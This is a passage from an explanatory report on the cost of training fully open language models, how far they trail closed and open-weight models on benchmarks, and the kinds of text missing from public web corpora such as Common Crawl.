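Prelude 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that appeared in December 2026, is about the most that $1 million could buy. OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using a public supercomputer. By the 6ND rule, the same training would cost roughly $750,000 in rented H100 time, not counting trials or interruptions.

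### Runs worth millions

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has the best public accounts of any run in the top tier. Ettinger and colleagues give the days and the number of chips for each stage, which makes it possible to work out the cost of each at $2 an hour:

| Stage | Days | H100s | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining, first part | 9.5 | 512 | 117,000 | $233,000 |
| Main pretraining, second part | 35 | 1,024 | 860,000 | $1,720,000 |
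| Selected mathematics, code and questions | 1.5 | 1,024 | 37,000 | $74,000 |
| Long documents | 1 | 1,024 | 25,000 | $49,000 |
| Post-training | 9 | up to 1,024 | 221,000 | $442,000 |
| Total | 56 | – | 1,260,000 | $2,520,000 |

The team's own figure of $2.75 million is higher because it includes all 1,024 chips for all 56 days, although the first part of pretraining used half of them. The post-training row also includes the whole cluster, which was not always busy, on the assumption that the team had reserved it.

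Crashes and other engineering problems were expensive. At the speed the team measured, 1,960 tokens a second per chip, the main stage should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. It took 977,000, and the extra hours were worth nearly $400,000. In post-training, a set of preference-training runs that should have taken 18 hours stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable, and reinforcement learning lost at least a day out of five.

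Post-training also involved many repeated runs. For the stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers, the team trained four versions in parallel, each on 256 chips, to find the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They had to search by experiment because the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining.

After the first release, the institute continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1, which would add about $226,000 to the cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists Olmo 3.1 at $2.75 million, but that figure leaves out the extra training. Neither figure includes the research behind the training recipe, which the institute did on models with seven billion parameters or fewer.

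Olmo 3.1 solved 78% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, and did well on programming. It was much weaker at recalling obscure facts, scoring 31% on a test about less famous people and things.

Marin's newest model, Marin 535B-A23B, is far larger. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small part of the model selects which of many groups of parameters process each token. The cost of training depends mainly on the number of active parameters, while the others give the model more room to store what it learns.

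Marin finished pretraining the model on 5 November 2026, after training it on 18 trillion tokens with donated computing. At $2 an hour, that computing would cost about $3.5 million by the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters. The same training would have cost $80 million if every parameter had been used for every token. The donation was probably worth more than $3.5 million, because moving tokens between groups on different chips wastes time.

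The design saves less when people run the model. All 535 billion parameters have to be in memory, which takes more than a terabyte at two bytes each. One machine with eight H100s cannot hold that much, so many organisations that might want the model could not run it at that precision.

### How real bills compare with the 6ND rule

Four of these projects published enough detail to compare their pretraining bills with the simple rule at $2 an hour:

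| Model | 6ND rule | Actual pretraining | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| ufakzeka-1 | $17 | $66 | $286 |
| Agaram 2.5B | $1,050 | $4,765 | $13,900 |
| Puro-2B | $23,300 | $6,890 | Not published |
| Olmo 3 32B, main stage | $1.5 million | $1.95 million | Not published |

The two smallest projects paid about four times what the rule predicts. Both rented H100s at around $4 an hour, double the assumed price. Each chip also did about 180 to 200 trillion useful operations a second, about half the assumed 400 trillion. The Allen Institute got close to 400 trillion per chip on a large cluster, with software that its engineers had spent years improving.

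An individual making a first attempt should probably budget four times the cost that the rule gives. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same money then buys half the parameters and half the tokens, so $10,000 would pay for pretraining a model with about four billion parameters on 80 billion tokens. The Turkish and Tamil totals suggest that the whole project costs three or four times as much as the pretraining run, though the Tamil total includes a complete earlier model.

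Even the full bills leave out work that other people paid for. Puro-2B and the Tamil model both used text from the DCLM corpus. *DataComp-LM* (2024) estimates that the experiments behind that corpus took about 1.2 million H100-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at $2 an hour.

### Who pays for the larger runs

Teke and Karpathy could train their models for less than the price of a laptop. The larger projects all had help, and none of the models, large or small, had to earn back its cost. An investment firm supplied chips for Puro-2B, Prelude 9B was trained on a public supercomputer, and donors provided the computing for Marin. The Allen Institute, set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, could dedicate 1,024 H100s to Olmo 3 for eight weeks.

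Falling costs reduce this dependence for any fixed level of ability. If the cost of training larger models fell 2.5-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, a run that costs $2.75 million today would cost about $175,000 in three years. Larger models may not follow that rate, since it comes from a model a twentieth the size of the larger Olmo 3. But most teams that receive a large grant of computing want to train something better than last year's model, so they spend the saving on more training.

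Donations also help because few providers will rent out 1,024 connected GPUs for just 56 days, even to a team that can pay. A donor or public computing centre already owns the machines and can lend them for the weeks a run needs, but the team has to accept the lender's timetable and hardware. A start-up that could find a short rental at the late-November price of $2.95 per GPU-hour would pay about $4.1 million for the GPU-hours in the Allen Institute's $2.75 million estimate.

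## How far do these models trail the leading ones?

In late 2025, the best fully open models were about level with open-weight models of the same size in mathematics but behind them in science and logic. They have since fallen further back. On a broad set of tests from October 2026, the highest-scoring fully open model got less than a third of the leader's points. The leaders are closed models, which people can use only through an online service because the developers keep the parameters secret.

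### Against models of similar size

Ettinger and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B with Olmo 3.1 Think, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo that works through a problem step by step before answering. They also tested two larger fully open models: K2-V2 70B, from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi, and Apertus 70B, from a Swiss public consortium. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Task | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 70B | Apertus 70B |
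|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics for schools | 78.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 83.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 9.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 80.1 | 88.3 | 79.2 | 9.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 57.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| MMLU | General knowledge across academic subjects | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 70.2 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 68.1 | 37.3 | 57.7 | 26.0 |
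| PopQA | Facts about less famous people and things | 30.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 33.6 |

Olmo's lead over Qwen on AIME is only about two problems out of 30, which could be chance. Its ten-point deficit on GPQA is harder to attribute to chance. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as many tokens, which may have taught it more science, but the two models are level on PopQA and close on MMLU. Olmo's largest lead is on IFBench, but Allen Institute researchers designed that test, so the lead should count for somewhat less.

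Apertus solved almost none of the competition problems but did best of the four models on obscure facts. It answers without long step-by-step working, as did the Allen Institute's previous 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2. That model scored 0.9% on AIME, the mathematics test, and 37.2% on PopQA, the test of obscure facts. Olmo 3.1 scored 77 points higher than OLMo 2 on AIME and six points lower on PopQA. Training a model to reason, much of which happens in post-training, therefore seems to matter far more for mathematics than the choice of web text.

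Independent results for Olmo are close to the institute's own. Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think*, a page from a company that resells access to models, lists 77% on AIME 2025 and 59% on the hardest part of GPQA. It also lists 0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which requires a model to complete computer tasks by typing commands. This may be partly because the institute trained a separate version of Olmo to use software tools.

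### Where both families stand now

Alibaba has released several newer models since Qwen 3. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, on a widely used index and was one point behind an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. The Allen Institute has not released a successor to Olmo 3.1 of the same size. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of Olmo's developers, gives Olmo 3 as the latest in its list of important fully open models. The Olmicro models that followed in November have at most 2.7 billion parameters.

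The strongest new family of fully open models comes from IFM, which released six models in September 2026 (Reuters, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that the largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Four of the six share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and IFM generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. These models therefore show what a fully open project can achieve with much more than a cleaned web crawl.

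Training the largest model on 22 trillion tokens would cost about $4.2 million by the 6ND rule. That is within the top budget tier, although generating the synthetic text would cost extra.

### The lag in months

In *Post-Training in the Open*, Marin's team estimates that Snowball, the 67-billion-parameter model it released in October 2026, is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size (Feuer, 2026). Marin ranks the models on each of a fixed set of tests and averages the ranks, so a lower number is better. Snowball averaged 8.13 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, averaged 8.93. The averages would have to differ by at least 4.14 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the two models are effectively tied. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, 14 months before Snowball, which is near the upper end of the estimated range.

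Marin also adjusted the ranks for the computing used to train each model. Snowball then came first, though its lead over the next model could be due to chance. Feuer calls the adjustment method immature, but if it is roughly right, Marin lags more because it has too little computing power than because its training methods are worse.

Teams with less money can be further behind. Puro-2B, from August 2026, performed worse than a Qwen 2.5 model that was almost two years old.

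Most published estimates measure a different lag, between the best open-weight models and the closed leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score, using an index that puts old and new models on a single scale. On 3 December 2026 the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

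Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measure, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at computer security. Their estimates of the lag behind closed models are:

| Estimate | Open-weight models measured | Lag |
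|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The best models since January, on average | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | The best models on long software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, the best at computer security | 6–7 months |

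In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them manage tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, which would put the best open-weight model of the time at about seven hours. Opus 4.6 has since had several successors, so those hours are out of date even if the ratio has held.

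Snowball probably trails the closed leaders by more than the 12 to 18 months obtained by adding the two lags (nine to fifteen months plus Raschka's three). Raschka's three months are the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 40 times as many parameters as Snowball. Feuer compared Snowball with small open-weight models, which trail the closed leaders by more than Kimi does. The two comparisons also used different tests. Measuring Snowball's full lag would require finding when a closed model first reached its level on the same tests.

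All these estimates cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Scores on current tests

The index that Willison cited comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, which replaced most of its tests in October 2026. Version 5 averages nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The open models' scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison that uses a slightly revised version:

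| Model | Type | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Secret | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 2,800 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 552 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open-weight | 27 | 20 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Fully open | 375 | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open-weight, with much of its data | 120 | 14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led when the company launched version 5, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. K2-Horizon has 14 times as many parameters as Qwen 3.8 27B but scores two points lower.

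Olmo 3.1, Apertus and K2-V2 have no score on this version of the index, although Artificial Analysis puts all three at the top of a separate ranking for openness. Olmo probably has no score because no company offers it as an online service. Older scores can't be used instead, because different versions of the index are not comparable. For example, K2-Horizon scored 47 when it came out in September, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reported, but its score fell to 18 because the tests had become harder.

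The gap is wide on long technical jobs. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model can change real software in a way the project's maintainers would accept. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 46% of tasks and the best open-weight model on 28%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research jobs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and most open-weight models less than 10%. But Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line jobs, beating every closed model.

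The best evidence on such work for K2-Horizon is its developer's own table. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* reports scores of 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an easier version, and 42.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 80.9% and 48.8%.

### How far to trust the scores

The usual search for test questions in training text misses reworded ones. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which outside researchers searched Olmo 3's training data and found that paraphrased test questions can make a model appear to improve more than it has. Nobody outside Alibaba can run the same check on Qwen, so leaked test questions may have skewed the comparison between Olmo 3 and Qwen in either model's favour.

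One way to look for leakage is to compare public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Artificial Analysis' index seems to fit this pattern. When the company moved to version 5, in which private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight, the best open-weight model fell from three points behind the leader to 12 points behind.

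Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists which tests are private, and the two on which Kimi trails furthest, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, are both public. On HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, Kimi scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The new tests are also harder, so they separate models that had similar scores on the old ones.

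Developers can make a model look better by choosing what to compare it with. IFM describes K2-Horizon as "competitive with closed frontier models", but the only closed models in its table are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The table omits GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which were stronger and already available. Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Mozilla, nearly 19 points more than K2-Horizon. In IFM's favour, it took the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis where it could. Marin has published its choice of tests and its ranking method, so outsiders can check its claims.

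Scores also depend on how much computing a model uses for each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the index at its highest setting and costs about $10 per task. At its lowest setting, it scores 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro, and costs about $1.

A model's size affects who can run it. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one H100, while K2-Horizon takes up 750 gigabytes and needs a server with several H100s. An organisation choosing between them on score and running cost alone would pick Qwen.

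The index is mostly English text, so it gives almost no information about models such as the Turkish and Tamil ones. A team working in a smaller language has to test candidate models itself.

### Where the gap matters

The gap matters least for routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive automated jobs, such as back-office processing. A company that sorts invoices can test a model on last year's invoices, and once the error rate is low enough, a more capable model adds little. The prediction covers open-weight models in general, so the company would still need to test a fully open model on its own invoices.

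K2-Horizon is also a reasonable choice for answering questions from documents that the user supplies. It scored 76% on a test of reasoning over long documents, and the three closed models in IFM's table scored between 73% and 78%. It is much weaker at recalling facts without documents, answering 23% of factual questions correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But when K2-Horizon could not answer correctly, it declined to answer about three quarters of the time, while Luna nearly always gave a wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, K2-Horizon would give about 20 wrong answers and Luna about 53, so a library or a law firm might well prefer K2-Horizon despite its weaker recall.

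The gap is wider on professional work with no single right answer. Graders compared models' reports, spreadsheets and similar work without knowing which model had produced them, and the results were converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. K2-Horizon's rating is 143 points below Claude Sonnet 5's, so it would lose about 70% of direct comparisons between the two. Even large open-weight models are weak at handling very long documents. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on finding several facts in a million tokens of text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

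The gap matters most in long software projects and original research, because an early mistake can spoil hours of later work. K2-Horizon solved 8.6% of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 21%. The gap also matters in computer security, where a defender using an older model may face attackers using a newer one.

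## What do the public corpora leave out?

The material missing from Common Crawl and Wikipedia includes pictures, recordings, and pages that the crawler missed or website owners withheld. Much of it has never been online. Even good filtering cannot recover this material. New snapshots have a different problem, because language models now write or edit a growing share of web pages.

### Images, sound and video

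Common Crawl saves a page's code but rarely its pictures. The code gives each picture's address, often with a short caption meant for blind readers. LAION, a German non-profit, used these links and captions to build LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Its volunteers searched Common Crawl's WAT files for captioned images, downloaded the pictures and scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a text. They threw away about 90% of the candidates.

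LAION published the links but not the pictures, so the dataset shrinks as websites close or move their files. The Pew Research Center checked a sample of pages that Common Crawl had saved between 2013 and 2023 and found that a quarter had disappeared by October 2023. Image links may well break faster, because a redesign can change a picture's address while the page stays online.

A text-only model loses little from this gap, but a model that has to read charts or photographs needs image data. A small organisation can add basic vision cheaply by joining an existing image model to an existing language model. Haotian Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 for LLaVA-1.5, using 1.2 million public examples. Training took about a day on eight A100s, the predecessor of the H100, and would cost less than $400 at $2 per chip per hour. Their image model was a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on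 400 million unpublished image–text pairs. Training an image model from scratch takes far more data than joining two existing models. Reduced-size copies of all the LAION-5B pictures took up about 240 terabytes in 2022, and storing two copies of that would take $14,000 worth of disks.

Speech is harder to replace. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. At 150 words a minute, that is nine billion words, or about 12 billion tokens. This is less than 1% of a modern training set, but it includes lectures, conversations and practical demonstrations that people seldom write down. Small teams can use Mozilla's free Common Voice recordings, which are suitable for speech recognition but consist largely of volunteers reading sentences aloud. Buying film is expensive. Reuters reported prices of $100 to $300 an hour in 2024.

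### Long documents

PDF was the third most common file format in Common Crawl in July 2021, after two forms of web page, according to Johnson of the PDF Association, an industry body. Many of these files are incomplete because Common Crawl stops saving a file once it reaches a size limit, mainly to avoid endless streams such as internet radio. Common Crawl raised the limit from 1 MiB (about a million bytes) to 5 MiB in March 2025.

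Few ordinary web pages reach even the old limit, but a scanned report or a thesis with many figures can easily exceed 5 MiB. Cutting off the end of a PDF loses more than its last pages, because the index that software uses to find each part is normally at the end of the file. All 104 snapshots used to build Dolma 3 date from before the limit rose.

Two projects have recovered much of this text. For FinePDFs, released in 2025, Hugging Face took PDFs from Common Crawl and downloaded the truncated ones again from their original addresses. The collection has about three trillion tokens from 475 million documents. The Allen Institute used its own crawler to gather academic PDFs and extracted their text with olmOCR, a model that reads page images. These papers became the academic part of Dolma 3 and supplied long documents for the training stage that taught Olmo 3 to handle long inputs.

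Small teams can therefore fill most of this gap by downloading a finished collection. They can also process their own documents with olmOCR, which the Allen Institute says costs less than $200 per million pages. At roughly 600 tokens a page, that is about $330 per billion tokens. The Tamil team's experience suggests that results can be much worse in other scripts, where text recognition makes more mistakes.

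### Pages the crawler never fetched

Common Crawl cannot say what percentage of the web it holds, because the web has no fixed size. A contributor to *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a discussion on the organisation's mailing list, calls the web infinite. For example, an online calendar can generate a new page for every future month. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that it held a "very, very small" share of all known addresses.

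The archive's coverage of any single website is also difficult to determine. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler tracks how often each page changes and revisits unchanged pages progressively less often. A snapshot can therefore omit a page that an earlier one contains, and a developer who uses only the latest snapshot will miss many stable pages, such as old reference articles.

Researchers can estimate a crawl's coverage from how much successive crawls overlap. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris and Paris (2026) used this method on a separate crawl of German academic websites and found that the crawl reached about 46% of the available addresses. For Common Crawl, Paris and colleagues applied a similar method to whole domains and estimated that each crawl picks up about 78% of the domains that come and go, in addition to the permanent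 core that every crawl visits. A domain counts as covered even if the crawler took only one page from it, so the number of missing pages remains unknown.

Common Crawl decides which sites to visit, and how thoroughly, mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other sites link to a site. The score is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x, and the sum runs over all other sites that can reach x. A site with direct links from 10 others, and links at two steps from another 100, scores 10 + 50 = 60. Centrality favours well-connected sites, whatever the quality of their writing.

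In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), who works for Common Crawl, tested whether its crawler takes more pages from the sites that are most useful for training. The test covered 5.65 million hosts (individual web addresses such as en.wikipedia.org) in a crawl from early 2024. It compared the share of each host's known pages that the crawler had fetched with the share of those fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, so the crawler covered good hosts no more thoroughly than bad ones.

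If the missing pages on each host are as good as the fetched ones, that crawl missed about 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. At 1,000 tokens a page, they would contain 58 billion tokens, compared with an average of 78 billion tokens of clean text per snapshot in Dolma 3. Many of the missing pages belong to national and regional news publishers and to scholarly repositories. British (.uk) hosts account for 23% of the missing pages but only 6% of the hosts.

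The missing pages are also concentrated on relatively few hosts. About 62% are on 369,534 hosts, an average of fewer than 100 pages per host. If a small team knew the addresses and requested one page from each host every ten seconds, it could finish an average host in about 16 minutes. These pages would total roughly 1.6 terabytes at Common Crawl's average page size, which a start-up could afford to download. Some sites would refuse the requests, and a few very large ones would take much longer.

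A team that runs its own crawler can also choose its pages more carefully. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from each host, scores them and then returns to the best hosts for the rest of its pages. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per download as a crawler that took the same small number of pages from every host. The advantage fell to 1.7 times with larger budgets. The simulation used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and Ostendorff did not train any models on the results. A crawler guided by quality scores could also neglect languages or kinds of writing that the scoring model undervalues.

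### Languages other than English

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. In its statistics for recent years, English is the main language of a little over 40% of pages, and no other language accounts for much more than 6%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among pages in the August 2026 snapshot with a reasonable amount of text, about 36% were labelled as entirely English, 25% as English combined with another language and 37% as containing no English.

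The size of the bias towards English depends on what Common Crawl is compared with. OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* that English makes up about 20% of the whole web, only slightly ahead of Chinese. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that half of the million most visited websites were mainly in English. Common Crawl's language mix is closer to that of the most visited sites than to that of the whole web.

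Some widely spoken languages make up an extremely small share of Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report based on Common Crawl's counts for August 2026, lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. In a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages, that would be about 280,000 pages of Gujarati and 100,000 of Amharic. The same arithmetic that gave 145 billion tokens of Arabic from 104 snapshots would give about three billion tokens of Gujarati and about one billion of Amharic.

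Some pages are present but mislabelled. Common Crawl's language detector recognises 160 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and a page in any other language gets a wrong label or none. Detectors also perform worse on the languages they cover that have little text online, so Common Crawl and several partners built a new test of 109 languages, described in *CommonLID* (2026).

This gap affects both fluency and local knowledge, such as how a country's courts or schools work. A small team can help reduce it, because native speakers know which local sites the crawler has missed. Vaughan, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that 67 volunteers contributed more than 4,700 addresses in languages other than English. The crawler can follow links from each address to many more pages. A team can also crawl those sites for very little money, but it cannot collect text that people never put online.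 For many languages, printed books and newspapers are a larger source than the web.

### Websites that refuse the crawler

Website owners can use a small file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys the file.

Blocking spread quickly after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would obey robots.txt. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. They found that within about a year, new robots.txt rules had fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, the cleaned corpus that Google built from Common Crawl for T5. The share was 28% for text from C4's most important, actively maintained sources. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews later research, which found that the growth in blocking then slowed and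 that a few sites have begun to invite AI crawlers.

Refusal rates vary greatly by type of site:

| Sites | Date | Share blocking CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most popular websites | Early 2024 | About 20% |
| One million most visited websites | August–September 2025 | 9.5% |
| About 500 news and media publishers | 2026 | 41.3% |

The first figure comes from Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, the second from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, and the third from *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Of the 63 crawlers IPTC checked, CCBot was the most widely blocked, slightly ahead of OpenAI's. Only 1.2% of publishers blocked Microsoft's search crawler, so publishers distinguish between search and AI training.

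The largest news organisations are the most likely to refuse crawling. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* found that CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, was among those they were least likely to allow. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that opted out of Common Crawl's archive in April 2026. The publishers also wanted Common Crawl to delete pages it had already saved.

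Counts based on robots.txt understate how many sites refuse Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. *Web Crawl Refusals*, a study of a snapshot from late 2023, found that some sites whose robots.txt files allowed CCBot refused it in other ways, for example with an error message or a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

There is good evidence that websites' refusals to be crawled have removed valuable sources. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that website owners now bar Common Crawl from collecting. They studied OpenAI's crawler in more detail and found that 55% of news outlets with a strong record of factual reporting barred it, compared with only 4% of those with a poor record. In the FineWeb releases they compared, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

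The evidence that this has made models worse is much weaker. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored random samples of FineWeb with the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu. The share of text that qualified as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Dongyang Fan and colleagues, 2025), which Common Crawl cites in its defence, compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without sites that had opted out. General knowledge hardly changed, probably because many other sites repeat the same facts. Leaving out major publishers did reduce biomedical performance.

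Blocks on Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, most affect coverage of current events and specialised fields. Older snapshots still contain many pages collected before their owners blocked the crawler, so a small team that uses them loses little general knowledge. The team can't fill the gap in recent news as easily, because publishers that block CCBot would probably block the team's own crawler too.

### What developers buy

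Large developers can pay for text they cannot crawl. The Wall Street Journal reported the prices of the two newspaper deals below, and Reuters reported the price of Google's deal with Reddit. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed its own figure, and an author made HarperCollins's offer public.

| Material | Buyer and seller | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
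| Newspapers | Amazon and The New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Forum posts | Google and Reddit, 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| Academic books and journals | Microsoft and Informa, 2024 | More than $10 million at the start |
| Trade books | Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 per title for three years |

Most of these prices exceed a small organisation's entire budget. At $5,000 a title, $1 million would buy 200 books, or about 27 million tokens if each book has 100,000 words. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same money would pay for training on more than 1.5 trillion tokens of free text. Less prestigious text is cheaper. In 2024 Reuters quoted a market rate of a tenth of a cent per word, so $1 million would buy about 1.3 billion tokens. At that rate, as much text as English Wikipedia contains would cost $5 million.

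Some developers digitise printed books themselves. Anthropic bought millions of them, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, according to a US court ruling from June 2025. Google had digitised more than 40 million books by 2019, mostly from libraries.

Small teams can get older books for free. In 2025 Harvard University's library released nearly a million public-domain volumes, which contain about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Most date from the 19th and early 20th centuries, so they are better for literature and history than for medicine or software.

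The value of newer books probably depends on the language. In 2024, Javier de la Rosa and colleagues, working with the National Library of Norway, trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted material. Non-fiction books and newspapers improved the results, while fiction may have made them slightly worse. A national library can be a better partner than a publisher for an institute working in a smaller language, because it already holds the text and may lend it for research at little cost.

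### Private documents and conversations

Most of what people write at work, including contracts, medical notes, internal reports, emails and the source code of commercial software, never reaches the web. The best-known public collection of office email dates from the investigation of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and has about half a million messages from some 150 employees. Public text therefore contains many finished reports but few of the drafts and discussions behind them, which may make models trained on it weaker at long office tasks.

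The leading developers also have only part of this material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train on business customers' data by default. They can pay professionals to write realistic examples, but a hospital or a law firm already holds thousands of real documents in its own field, which are hard to buy. If patients' or clients' rights allow it to use these documents, it needs no licence from a publisher. Removing names and other private details is then likely to be the main expense.

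Records of how people use chatbots are the most unequally distributed resource. They show what people ask and where the model fails. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and in August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions. WildChat, a leading public collection, has a million conversations containing about 2.5 million exchanges. The Allen Institute and its partners gathered them by offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. Axios reported that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, which is about 2.5 million every minute and a half.

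Conversation data mainly affects how helpful an assistant is and has little effect on its general knowledge. A small organisation can collect its own by offering a free service, as WildChat did, but the service needs enough users for the records to be useful.

### Are new snapshots getting worse?

Visokay and colleagues have made the most thorough estimate of how much machine-written text Common Crawl contains. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. To measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for machine writing, they used pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. They used texts of known origin to measure how often the detectors missed machine writing.

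After these corrections, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. It varied widely by type of page:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Entirely in English | 32.8% |
| Without any English | 17.0% |
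| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |
| On the best-connected sites | 11.6% |
| On the least-connected sites | 27.5% |

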